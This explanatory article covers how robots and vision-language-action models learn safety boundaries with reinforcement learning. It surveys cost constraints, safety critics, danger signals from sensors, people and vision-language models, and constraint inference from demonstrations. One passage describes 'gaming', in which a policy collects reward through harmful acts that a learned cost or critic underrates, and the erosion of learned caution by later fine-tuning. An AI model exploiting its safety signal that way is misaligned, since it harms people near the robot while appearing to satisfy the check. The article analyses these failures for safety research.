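# Learning safety boundaries with reinforcement learning during model fine-tuning

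## What a safety boundary is

A safety boundary separates situations in which a machine can still avoid harm from those in which it no longer can. For a car driving toward a wall, the boundary lies some distance in front of the wall, and that distance depends on the car's speed and brakes. The term can also simply mean the line between permitted and forbidden acts. Engineers can calculate a vehicle's boundary if they have its equations of motion. But many newer robots act on camera images and written instructions in kitchens and offices, where nobody can supply such equations. Researchers therefore try to learn the boundary from data, often with reinforcement learning, and then use it to constrain a model during fine-tuning.

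### Reward and cost

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. At each step it observes a state (a car's position and speed, say), takes an action (pressing the brake) and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the task. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a whole run, usually multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value function gives the expected discounted total from a given state onwards under a policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as a measure of immediate performance and value as a measure of long-run performance. This difference matters for safety because a state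 can look harmless now and still lead to harm later.

Developers usually build a large policy by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on new data or a new reward, rather than from scratch. A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, usually built on a VLM, that turns images and an instruction into movements. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes how developers made well-known VLAs such as RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 by fine-tuning VLMs on large collections of robot trajectories. Developers often fine-tune a VLA again for a particular robot or job.

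None of this mentions harm. The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which keeps a second number beside the reward: a cost, never negative, charged for unsafe behaviour. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, a method for fine-tuning VLAs, write the objective in this form:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ) ] ≤ d

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, c is the cost, d is the budget, and E is the average over the policy's runs. A common solution is to train the policy on r − λc, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost that rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls otherwise. SafeVLA, an earlier method for VLAs, works this way.

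The constraint in that formula limits the average cost over many runs and does not forbid any single violation. Suppose that a crash has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the budget is 0.1 per run without discounting. A policy that crashes on every tenth run then satisfies the constraint. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process with a maximum temperature, which can exceed that maximum in some episodes and still satisfy the constraint on expected cost.

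### The car that has not crashed yet

A car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and maximum braking u needs v²/(2u) to stop, which here is 100/10 = 10 m. At 8 m from the wall, the car is still undamaged, but even if the driver immediately brakes as hard as possible, it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

The failure set contains the states that are themselves harmful, in this example the collision. The safe set contains the states from which some way of acting keeps the system out of the failure set permanently. At 8 m the car is in neither set. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the braking problem to show why a robot that monitors only its distance to obstacles can enter such a state without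 detecting it. The safety boundary is the edge of the safe set, which at this speed is 10 m from the wall. Control theorists call the largest possible safe set the viability kernel. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) states that a system that leaves the viability kernel will fail within finite time.

The safety margin is a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For a car driving toward a wall, the margin can be the distance to the wall, so at 8 m it is +8. A second number is the lowest margin the car will reach if the driver does everything right from now on. If the car needs 10 m to stop under full braking and could pass through the wall, it would come to rest 2 m beyond the surface, so this number is −2. The sign of the margin shows whether the car has crashed, and the sign of the second number shows whether a crash is now unavoidable.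 Learning a safety boundary is, in effect, learning where the second number crosses zero. A penalty given only on impact does not directly help with this, because at 8 m the car has not yet received one.

The safety boundary depends on the system's physics. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 40 m, and at 10 m/s with brakes half as strong it is 20 m. The boundary also depends on uncertainty. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys an analysis in which the safe set excludes every state from which a disturbance within assumed limits, such as a gust of wind, could force the system into failure however it is controlled. People, however, decide what belongs in the failure set. For a racing car, *Safety with Agency* (2025) includes both leaving the track and touching another vehicle.

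A learned boundary can be wrong in either direction. If it classifies the 15 m mark as unsafe, the car brakes early and wastes time. If it classifies the 8 m mark as safe, the car crashes. The second mistake is a false-safe error, in which the boundary allows a state or action that leads to harm.

### One boundary for many tasks

The 10 m line is the same whether the car is parking or delivering a parcel, because the braking calculation doesn't depend on the car's destination. The task policy, the part of the system that chooses actions to complete a task, has to be different for each. The boundary's independence from the task is the main attraction of learning it separately. Derajić points out that one safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would cross the boundary, can supervise a conventional planner, a learned policy or a human operator without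 requiring changes to any of them.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, tried to transfer a safety boundary from one task to another. In simulated settings where failure did no damage, they trained a safety critic, a learned function that scores how safe an action is in a given state, including its later consequences. They then used the critic to constrain a policy as it learned a harder task. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s had to learn to run at 0.4 m/s. With the critic, it fell about 5 per cent of the time during the new training, about a third as often as without it. The critic also made a robot hand drop a cube less often, but it was too restrictive in that task, and the unconstrained policy ended up performing better.

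So the boundary can carry over to a new task, with limits. It depends on the agent's body and surroundings, and a heavier load or a slippery floor will shift it even if the goal stays the same. The critic of Srinivasan and colleagues also estimates the chance of failure under one particular cautious policy, whereas the safe set in the braking example assumes the best possible driver. The critic's estimates therefore partly reflect how that policy behaves, even when they are used for a new task.

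In theory, adding a large penalty for crashing to the task reward could replace a separate safety boundary. Massiani and colleagues proved that, for deterministic systems and under mild assumptions, some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever avoidance is possible, and any larger penalty also works. But the size of a sufficient penalty depends on the task reward, the discount factor and the dynamics, and designers often cannot compute the minimum. A very large penalty can also hamper exploration when a program has to learn the policy by trial. Finally, the resulting value function is specific to one task, so the old penalty may no longer suffice if the reward changes.

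### Where the learned boundary sits

A developer can store what a system has learned about harm in a cost function, in a safety critic, or only in the task policy's own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The choice affects the risks of gaming and erosion. Gaming means that a policy scores well on the learned boundary or its signal either without being safer or by giving up the task. Erosion means that later training destroys a boundary that earlier measurements had detected.

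With a learned cost function, the boundary is part of the training objective. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) replaces the hand-written cost in the CMDP with a learned one. The policy then trains against that function for as long as the developer continues training. This makes the boundary vulnerable to gaming, because the policy can learn to collect reward through harmful acts to which the function assigns too low a cost. The function itself is less prone to erosion, because fine-tuning the policy does not change it. But it gives no protection if the next developer fine-tunes on task reward alone.

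A separate safety critic can shape training and then stay on as a filter while the robot works. Changing the task policy doesn't alter the critic's weights, but the critic may become less accurate because the new policy takes the robot into states the critic wasn't trained on. Tayal and Nambi keep training theirs alongside the VLA for this reason. A policy that learns by maximizing the critic's score can still exploit the critic's errors, because an action the critic overrates can score as high as one that is truly safe. Derajić similarly notes that in robot navigation, an error in a learned planning objective may only reduce efficiency, while an error in a learned constraint can make an unsafe motion appear feasible.

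Finally, the boundary can exist only as a tendency of the task policy to avoid certain actions, as in ShieldVLA. A critic guides the training, and the VLA then runs without a safety check. This is fast and takes little computation, and there is no longer a score for the policy to exploit. But the same weights produce both the caution and the skill, so every later round of fine-tuning can change both. The boundary also can't be inspected directly, so the only way to find out whether it is still there is to observe the robot in dangerous situations, real or simulated.

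### Toys and knives

So far harm has meant a crash or a fall, and the limits have been physical ones on positions, speeds and forces. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for VLAs, starts from a different kind of case, in which a robot hands a baby a toy and then a knife. The arm may move in exactly the same way both times. Similarly, putting a plug-shaped object into a power socket can take the same skill as putting it into a harmless slot, and dropping somebody's wallet into a bin can take the same skill as dropping in rubbish. These limits of meaning depend on what the objects are, who is present and what the instruction asks for.

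A distance sensor cannot provide a safety margin for a knife near a baby, because the system has to recognise both and understand how they relate. Researchers therefore use vision-language models (VLMs) to judge danger. This kind of boundary is also harder to separate from the task. A car's stopping distance is the same whatever its errand, but whether a robot may pick up a knife depends a good deal on whether it is about to cut bread or give the knife to a child. When a boundary depends on what objects and actions mean, the state therefore has to include the instruction.

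The distinction between harm and the point of no return also applies to robots, at least roughly. Chen and colleagues record separately when a robot enters a nearly irreversible configuration and when the hazard is complete, so they don't count a policy as safe if it carries a knife to a baby but fumbles the handover. Physical skill and caution are easy to confuse in such tests. When they fine-tuned VLAs only on harmless tasks, the models got better at those tasks and also became more likely to carry out the matched hazardous ones.

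### Why learn it, and from what

Even physical limits can be hard to write down. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. Anybody can recognize a spill in a photograph, but it is very hard to define one in terms of the bag's shape and the arm's motion. It is even harder to say when a spill becomes inevitable if the arm pulls too quickly. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise say that when a robot falls over or drops something, the failure is easy to identify but hard to express as a constraint.

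A person, or a classifier trained on labelled images, can recognise failures, and reinforcement learning can then work backwards to find the earlier states that lead to them. Learning can be useful even when the failure set is simple, because the computation needed for an exact solution over a grid of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at about six variables.

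One objection to learning a safety boundary is that a system can learn about harm only from examples of harm. Srinivasan and colleagues raise this objection and propose collecting failures in ways that cause little new harm: in simulation, with a slow robot, with a person standing by, or from records of past accidents. Nakamura and colleagues use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. They trained it on a mixture of successes, random movements and unsafe demonstrations, then searched for the boundary inside the simulator, without needing further real failures. Chen and colleagues consider it costly and possibly dangerous to have people steer a robot through hazardous acts, so they generate simulated examples in which the robot turns back before failure becomes unavoidable.

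These answers reduce the harm but don't fully answer the objection. Training still requires some real failures, such as spilled sweets, and the harmless failures have to resemble the harmful ones. The safety proof of Srinivasan and colleagues requires the earlier training data to cover the states and actions that the robot meets during fine-tuning. But a practice environment where falling does no damage differs, almost by definition, from the places where it does. The gap is small for a bag of sweets, since a laboratory can spill as many as it likes. Nobody will collect real examples of robots handing knives to babies, so a boundary for that case has to rest on simulations, staged scenes and the judgement of other models.

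## Choosing the signal that marks danger

Every method for learning a safety boundary starts from a signal, a number or label that marks some moments as dangerous. The signal can come from a contact sensor, a distance measurement, a person or another model. These sources differ in cost, in how much warning they give before harm occurs, and in the mistakes they make. The mistakes deserve the most attention because reinforcement learning will train the model to avoid whatever the signal marks, even if that is dim lighting or a view with no road in it.

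### Labels from sensors and simulators

The simplest signal is a binary failure label, which is 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. A bumper switch or a simulator can supply it easily, and people rarely dispute whether it is right. But the label changes only once the crash happens, which for the car approaching the wall at 10 m/s is a second after the last chance to brake. A safety critic can learn to predict crashes from earlier states, though only the kinds of crash that the training data contain. The label is also the same whether a robot misses a vase by a centimetre or by a metre.

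A signed distance distinguishes those two robots. It is the safety margin from the braking example minus any clearance the designer wants. Tayal and Nambi use one in Dubins-VL, a simulated car that steers around circular obstacles at constant speed. Their margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.3 units, which gives the critic information at every step, whether or not the car crashes. A simulator provides this distance directly. A real robot needs sensors that locate every relevant object, and for a spilled bag of sweets, there is no obvious distance to measure. Distance also leaves out speed. A parked car and a moving one 8 m from the wall have the same margin, so the critic still has to learn how their danger differs.

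Sometimes each run has only one safety label. Someone watches the run, or checks the room afterwards, and notes whether anything unsafe happened. This takes a few seconds per run, but the label doesn't show when the unsafe event happened. Suppose the robot knocks over a lamp in frame 90 of a 100-frame run. A developer who copies the "unsafe" label to every frame also marks dozens of frames in which the robot was crossing an empty floor. Over many runs these errors partly average out, because empty floor appears in both safe and unsafe runs, while frames with a lamp right beside the robot come mostly from unsafe ones. The errors don't average out when the unsafe runs share some harmless feature. For example, if most accidents happen in one dim room, the model will learn to treat dim light as dangerous.

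### Stops, corrections and comparisons

A supervisor who presses a stop button or takes over the controls can mark danger before harm occurs, including harm that no sensor detects, but this requires the person's continuous attention. The signal also comes later than the supervisor's judgement. If the supervisor of the car needs one second to react, the car covers 10 m in that time, so a stop that takes effect at the 10 m line reflects a decision made at 20 m. A developer who treats the moment of the stop as the start of danger will place the boundary 10 m closer to the wall than where the supervisor first saw a problem.

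When a supervisor stops a robot, nobody finds out whether it would have crashed. A nervous supervisor's record can therefore look much like an accurate one's, but a boundary learned from the nervous supervisor will be too restrictive. The lack of a stop is also ambiguous, since the supervisor may have judged the situation safe, looked away, or come to trust the robot too much. If the supervisor steers the robot out of trouble instead of stopping it, the correction also provides an example of a better action, as a demonstration does.

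People can also judge harm after the fact, by comparing two recordings or two written answers and choosing the more harmful one. Many people find this easier than giving each a mark out of ten. A developer can then fit a cost model C, a learned function that assigns each item a cost, so that it predicts the choices:

P(A judged more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B)))

If A has a cost of 3 and B a cost of 1, the model predicts that people will pick A as more harmful about 88 per cent of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 5 to every cost leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank items by harm but cannot determine where harm begins. This is a serious gap, because a safety boundary has to mark that point.

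In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a method for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compared answers for harmfulness and also marked each one as safe or unsafe. The cost model was trained to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one, so that zero marked the boundary between them. Annotators judged helpfulness separately, so the reward model and the cost model learned from different comparisons, and a Lagrange multiplier then balanced reward against cost. The cost function in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* is also learned from preferences. Several of the *Safe RLHF* researchers also worked on SafeVLA, which applies the constrained training to robots but takes its costs from a simulator.

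Severity is harder to recover than the zero point. The formula estimates how much worse A is than B from how often people disagree about the pair. If everyone agrees that a fatal crash is worse than a scrape, and that a scrape is worse than a clean run, the data put no upper limit on either gap, and the fitted severities depend on technical details of training. A safety limit on their sum may then treat one death as equivalent to an arbitrary number of scrapes. Comparisons of whole recordings also have the same timing problem as episode labels. Annotators can only penalise harm they can see in the clip.

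### Five questions about each frame

A VLM can judge the safety of every camera frame, which is useful when a robot has no distance sensor and nobody has time to label frames. Asking it to rate a frame's safety from 1 to 10 gives unstable answers. In ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi instead use a rubric of several narrower questions, each scored from 0 to 1, with descriptions of what several of the scores mean. For a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, a proximity score of 0.3 means an obstacle is visible but small, and 1.0 means it dominates the frame.

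The table below applies the TurtleBot rubric to an invented frame, in which an obstacle is straight ahead and fairly close.

| Question | Weight | Example score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Is the robot heading towards it? | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Is there contact, or almost contact? | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Is part of the obstacle out of view? | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
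| How little room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Total severity, ρ** | **19 at most** | | **9.4** |

The designers chose the weights by hand. A severity of 9.4 has no fixed meaning yet, because nothing so far determines where safe ends and unsafe begins. For that, the pipeline uses one label per episode, copies it to every frame of the episode, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

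P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aρ + b)), and safety margin = −(aρ + b)

The fit determines only a and b, and it gives safe and unsafe frames equal total weight. If a = 0.5 and b = −4, the margin crosses zero at a severity of 8, and the example frame has a margin of −(4.7 − 4) = −0.7, slightly on the unsafe side. The safety critic trains on these margins as if they were measured distances.

Splitting the judgement into questions makes mistakes easier to repair. Tayal and Nambi look for pairs in which the pipeline ranks an unsafe frame as safer than a safe one, show both frames to a larger VLM, and ask it to propose a question that would have distinguished them. On the TurtleBot task, the original rubric could give the margin the wrong sign when the camera was inside an obstacle. The repair added questions about the obstacle's edge and about overlap between the obstacle and the robot. The pipeline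 also needs little compute. Scoring 25,600 frames from 256 runs took about 26 minutes on eight GPUs, and the robot makes no VLM calls after training.

The scores are weak indicators of danger in individual frames. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe frame gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On 160 selected TurtleBot frames, the AUC for the difficult cases just before contact was 0.512 with the five original questions and 0.608 with all seven. A smaller VLM scored 0.500 with the original questions because it gave every question the same answer on a given frame.

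On Safety-CHORES Nav, a simulated household navigation task, the AUC over all frames was 0.548. That figure somewhat understates the scorer's performance because the comparison used labels for whole episodes, and even a perfect judge would disagree with an "unsafe" label on a frame of empty floor. But the VLM's prompt for this task is also defective, because it begins with a statement that the simulator has detected a collision or safety violation, although the pipeline also uses it on ordinary frames.

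### The rubric against simpler signals

To test what the rubric contributed, Tayal and Nambi replaced its margin with a binary collision signal (+1 while the robot was safe, −5 on collision) and left the rest of ShieldVLA unchanged. They counted a run as a success only if the robot completed the task without any violation. Cumulative cost is the average amount of unsafe behaviour per run.

| Task | Success, binary | Success, rubric | Cost, binary | Cost, rubric |
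|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Franka-Reach (robot arm) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |

The rubric clearly raised success on TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, but the cost on both tasks more than doubled. Successful runs have no cost, so all of it comes from the unsuccessful ones. On TurtleBot-Nav, 46 per cent of the rubric policy's runs were unsuccessful, with an average cost of about 15 each. The binary policy failed in 69 per cent of runs, but those runs had an average cost of only about 4. Fewer but worse failures may be a good exchange for a delivery robot in an empty warehouse, but they are a poor one where a long collision does much more damage than an unfinished job.

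Tayal and Nambi say that the binary signal collapses performance on three of the four tasks, but their figures support this for only two. On Safety-CHORES Nav, the difference in success is 0.03, or one standard deviation of the rubric policy's results over three training seeds, and they give no standard deviation for the binary policy. On Safety-CHORES Fetch, where the robot also has to pick things up, the binary policy succeeded more often but had a higher cost. Their explanation for the weaker results is plausible. A binary signal doesn't show how close the robot is to a collision, so the critic may classify too much of the space as unsafe and keep the robot away from its goal.

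The rubric was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because its calibration uses only one label per run, while the binary signal marks a collision at the exact step where it happens. A developer without a contact sensor couldn't use the binary signal at all. On Dubins-VL, the only task where the rubric was compared with a true distance, it came fairly close. A critic trained on the exact signed distance reached a success rate of 0.38 and a cost of 1.13, against 0.32 and 1.30 for the rubric. However, this task uses a view from directly above, which makes the gaps between the car and obstacles unusually easy to see.

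It is hard to tell how much the VLM's judgement matters, because Tayal and Nambi obtained nearly the same TurtleBot policy with a VLM that could barely distinguish safe frames from unsafe ones. With this smaller VLM, whose AUC was between 0.500 and 0.550, the finished policy succeeded in 56 per cent of runs with a cost of 7.59. With the larger VLM, the figures were 54 per cent and 6.90. The larger VLM did somewhat better when the colours or lighting changed. Some of the benefit may come from other parts of the method, or simply from having a signal that varies smoothly. The ablations do not include a policy trained on shuffled or constant scores, which would help to separate these explanations.

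### Claims of advance warning

Many projects use a simpler VLM score based on CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors and measures how closely they match. The developer writes captions describing safe driving and others describing danger, then compares each frame with both groups. CLIP stays frozen, meaning it gets no further training for the task. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (June 2026) claimed that this kind of score can detect danger before a collision. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, adds the average danger score to the update of the Lagrange multiplier, so the weight on cost can rise before collisions accumulate.

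The evidence for the danger score includes one example run of FormulaOne, a simulated race, in which the score rose several steps before the car hit a barrier. A confidence value calculated from the captions predicted the simulator's collision cost with an AUC of 0.82 on one track and 0.78 on a harder one. The Lagrange multiplier rose faster during training with the danger score than without it. In MetaDrive Medium, a traffic simulation, the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 41 to 26 per cent.

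Apart from the single example, none of these results measures how long before a collision the score changes, and accidents can fall for many reasons. In the same study, removing the danger score from the multiplier update raised the average cost on the harder FormulaOne track only from 40.2 to 40.7, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In September, the same researchers tested whether CLIP's scores could be used to predict collisions (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*). They took steps at which the car was not touching anything and checked whether the scores were higher when a collision followed within the next 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They tested two kinds of policy, with 180 episodes each. All 96 AUCs were below 0.5, ranging from 0.149 to 0.497. Counting the steps since the start of the episode predicted collisions better, with AUCs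 of 0.512 to 0.614. The researchers also found that the earlier AUCs of 0.82 and 0.78 measured how well the scores detected contact at that moment, on the same frames they had used to tune the confidence value.

The other evidence also weakened. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the training logs without the danger score, the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. In a new comparison on MetaDrive Medium, they found no detectable difference between the rate with the method (28 per cent) and without it (26 per cent). With the method, the rate fell on the hardest MetaDrive setting but rose on the easiest. They did not measure the warning time in MetaDrive, so the September result rules out a rising danger score only for the FormulaOne track.

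A score with an AUC of 0.15 is still informative, because it usually falls before a collision. The match with the safe captions should fall if it is a useful warning, but the match with the danger captions fell too, when it should have risen.

### What the score responds to

In October, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, investigated the cause of the fall. They scored recordings of FormulaOne policies that had never received the score, so the score could not have influenced how the cars drove. Their scorer averages a frame's similarity to four safe captions and subtracts its average similarity to four danger captions. It then converts the difference, m, into a confidence value between 0 and 1:

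κ = |2 / (1 + e^−100m) − 1|

Differences of 0.02 and −0.02 both give a confidence κ of about 0.76, because the formula discards the sign. In this camera view the difference was positive on 99 per cent of steps, so a lower κ nearly always meant a smaller lead for the safe captions.

The main analysis covered three policies, 180 episodes and 130 collisions, each after at least 20 steps without contact. Compared with other moments in the same episode, the confidence value dropped about 20 steps before a collision, or 0.8 seconds at FormulaOne's 25 steps per second. It then stayed low without falling further as the collision approached.

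A barrier getting closer appears to explain only a small part of the drop that CLIP shows before a collision. Tetteh and Fleming compared each moment before a collision with collision-free moments at which the hazards were at a similar distance and, in some versions, in a similar direction or a similar time away. If closeness caused the drop, the difference between them should have disappeared, but it shrank only from 0.160 to between 0.131 and 0.153 on the 0-to-1 scale.

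Tetteh and Fleming also divided the moments by distance to the nearest hazard. The score dropped by 1.37 standard deviations when the hazard was far away, but by only 0.34 when it was near, and the uncertainty range for the smaller drop included zero. A hazard detector's score should drop more when the hazard is near. They did not test the difference between the two figures, so the ordering is only suggestive, but it fits another explanation. A racing car often leaves the racing line before it hits anything. Its camera then captures less of the track, and the picture no longer resembles the scene the captions describe.

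Tests with altered captions support this explanation. Tetteh and Fleming rewrote the four safe captions to mean the opposite, so that "centered on the track" became "not centered on the track". Before a collision, the match with the negated captions fell by 0.507 standard deviations, almost as much as the 0.527 for the originals. Captions about unrelated subjects, such as a bowl of fruit, matched better before a collision. The match dropped clearly for individual captions that described the car's position on the track, but not for the two that mentioned a collision without describing the track. In this version of CLIP, the subject of a caption seems to matter far more than whether it describes safety or danger.

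Another test removed the contrast between safe and danger captions by averaging a frame's similarity to all eight. This average dropped 73 per cent as much as the original difference between the groups did. The contrast still had some value, because the intended division produced the third-largest drop of the 70 ways to divide the captions into two groups of four. The two divisions that produced larger drops both mixed safe and danger captions. CLIP's text vectors help to explain this result. On average, a safe caption was as similar to a danger caption as to another safe one, with a cosine similarity of 0.883 in both cases, so the model had little distinction to use.

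Camera position also mattered. Tetteh and Fleming rendered identical drives from four positions and, over ten policies, found a clear drop only in the driver's view. They had predicted the same result for two other simulated tasks, but in one the drop appeared in three of the four views, and in the other only from overhead. They then suspected that the score worked wherever the camera could see the hazards well, so they made the flat hazards in the overhead case taller without changing the robot's path. This did not detectably shift the advantage towards the robot's own camera. No rule currently exists for choosing a camera position in advance, and a score that passes a test from one position may be useless from another.

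These findings apply most firmly to one small version of CLIP and one set of captions. A larger CLIP model separated the safe and danger captions better, and its danger score rose before collisions. Nobody has yet run the caption and distance tests on that model, so it is unclear whether the rise reflects the hazard. The findings also may not apply to ShieldVLA, whose VLM answers separate questions about proximity and heading, but a developer could test it in the same way by reversing a question, moving the camera or comparing frames at matched distances.

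### A constant in place of the score

A score that misreads danger might still be useful if policies trained with it crash less. Tetteh and Fleming tested this on the hardest MetaDrive setting. Their training method adds a bonus to the task reward, and the VLM's confidence value controls the size of that bonus. They trained some policies with the real value, some with a constant of 0.85, some with values recorded from a different episode, and some without any VLM. The recorded values varied over time as real ones do but were unrelated to the current frame.

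| Confidence value | Share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost |
|---|---|
| No VLM | 28.1% |
| Calculated from the current frame | 19.2% |
| Constant at 0.85 | 17.6% |
| Recorded from another episode | 21.0% |

The constant did about as well as the real value. The gap of 1.6 percentage points was well within chance, although the experiment was too small to show that the two are equivalent. The constant outperformed using no VLM by 10.6 points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). The true size of that advantage is uncertain because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 13.3 points.

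The control sets only the confidence value to a constant. In the September version of the method, Tetteh and Fleming calculate the bonus by multiplying that value by how well the frame matches the safe captions. If the October experiment used the same formula, policies with the constant still received a bonus that varied a little with the image. The result therefore shows that the improvement doesn't depend on a confidence value that follows the current frame, though the images may still have contributed. Either way, a lower accident rate after training is weak evidence that a VLM recognises danger, for ShieldVLA as much as for VLM-Safe-RL.

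Most of this evidence concerns collisions, where developers need a VLM least because a contact sensor or distance measurement is usually cheaper and easier to verify. A VLM is easier to justify for harms that depend on what an object is and who is involved, such as handing a knife to a baby. ShieldVLA's household rubric begins to address such harms with questions about sharp, hot or fragile objects, but its scores on individual frames were close to chance. For now, a developer who needs a VLM for these harms should treat its score as unproven and test it on the specific robot, camera and hazards involved.

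### Checks before training

A developer can run most of the checks below on existing recordings or a small set of staged ones, but the constant-score control requires a short trial with separate policies before the main training begins.

| Signal | How early it can warn | Likely failure | Check before training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary failure label | On impact | Treats a near miss like a wide berth | Stage known contacts and near misses, and confirm that the data contain every important kind of failure |
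| Signed distance | At every step | Ignores speed and harms without a clear distance | Compare outcomes at the same distance but different speeds, and check the sign against recorded contacts |
| One label per episode | No timing | Marks harmless frames and shared background features as unsafe | Label the frames of some runs by hand, and test whether the fitted score separates safe from unsafe frames within a run |
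| Human stops and corrections | Before harm, after a reaction delay | Reflects nervousness, inattention or misplaced trust | Measure the delay, replay stopped runs in simulation without the stop, and have a second person review runs without one |
| Preference-trained cost model | No timing if people compare whole runs | Has no natural zero and an unreliable scale of severity | Test it on new items with separate safe or unsafe labels, including rare and severe harms |
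| VLM score | Possibly before harm, but only a test can show it | Follows the scenery, the wording or the camera angle | Score policies that never receive it, match hazard distances, reverse the captions or questions, change the camera, and compare training with a constant score |

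## Inferring the boundary from demonstrations

All the signals in the previous section need a person, a sensor or a model to mark danger. Recordings of skilled people at work contain no such marks, but they can still reveal a boundary. If a courier always takes the long way round a building, an onlooker may guess that something is wrong with the shorter route. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) makes the same kind of inference. The developer supplies a reward and a set of demonstrations, and the algorithm searches for the constraint that best explains why the demonstrators passed up reward.

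The developer has to supply the reward so that only the constraint is left to find, because many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A developer could also train a robot to copy the demonstrators, but a copied policy mostly covers the tasks they performed, whereas a constraint might also apply to tasks that nobody demonstrated.

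### The cost of a detour

Most ICRL methods model demonstrators as people who usually choose the better path but sometimes don't. The probability of a trajectory τ, a complete run from start to finish, is then:

P(τ) = e^r(τ) / Z if τ avoids everything forbidden, and P(τ) = 0 otherwise

Here r(τ) is the total reward of the run, and Z is the sum of e^r over the runs that the constraint permits, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of their probabilities. Forbidding runs that nobody demonstrated lowers Z and raises the likelihood, most of all when those runs would have earned a high reward.

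Suppose that a robot can reach its goal by only two paths. The short path takes 4 steps and passes through cells A, B and C, while the long path takes 6 steps through other cells. Each step has a reward of −1. Without a constraint, the probability of the long path is:

e^−6 / (e^−4 + e^−6) ≈ 0.119

The likelihood of ten demonstrations all taking the long path is then 0.119¹⁰, or about 6 in ten billion. Forbidding the short path leaves only the long one, which raises the likelihood to 1.

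Real problems have too many possible runs to list, so ICRL estimates Z by training a policy. The algorithm trains the policy on the known reward under the current constraint, compares the policy's runs with the demonstrations, and tightens the constraint where the policy goes but the demonstrators don't. It repeats these steps until the runs match the demonstrations. In the example, the first policy takes the short path 88 per cent of the time. After the algorithm forbids that path, the second policy takes the long path, as the demonstrators did, and the loop stops.

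When states are continuous, a neural network usually replaces the list of forbidden cells. It gives each action in each state a feasibility φ between 0 and 1, and the feasibility of a run is the product of these values. Each update raises φ along the demonstrations and lowers it along the policy's own runs. Liu and colleagues note that these two changes conflict where the runs overlap the demonstrations, which slows training and can make safe states look unsafe.

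### Seven constraints that fit equally well

The ten demonstrations don't show which cell of the short path is dangerous. Forbidding only A, only B or only C gives a likelihood of 1, and so does forbidding any two of them or all three. A thousand more demonstrations of the long path wouldn't distinguish between these seven constraints. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability.

The choice between them matters on the next errand. Suppose the danger is an open stairwell at B, and the algorithm forbids only A. The robot still avoids the whole short path on the original errand, but on another errand it may enter B from the side, which is a false-safe error. If the algorithm forbids all three cells, the robot avoids the stairwell but can no longer use the two harmless cells.

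An algorithm can explain any set of demonstrations by forbidding everything that the demonstrators didn't visit, but a robot under that constraint can do little except repeat the demonstrated paths. ICRL methods therefore usually add a penalty for the size of the constraint, so that they forbid only what is necessary to explain the detours. In the example, this penalty leads the algorithm to forbid one cell rather than two or three, but A, B and C remain tied. The neural-network version doesn't break the tie either, because every run on the short path passes through all three cells and each update lowers their feasibility equally.

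More varied demonstrations can reduce this uncertainty. If somebody starts elsewhere and walks through A and C, only B remains suspect. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses the start and goal positions for which a new demonstration should reduce the uncertainty most.

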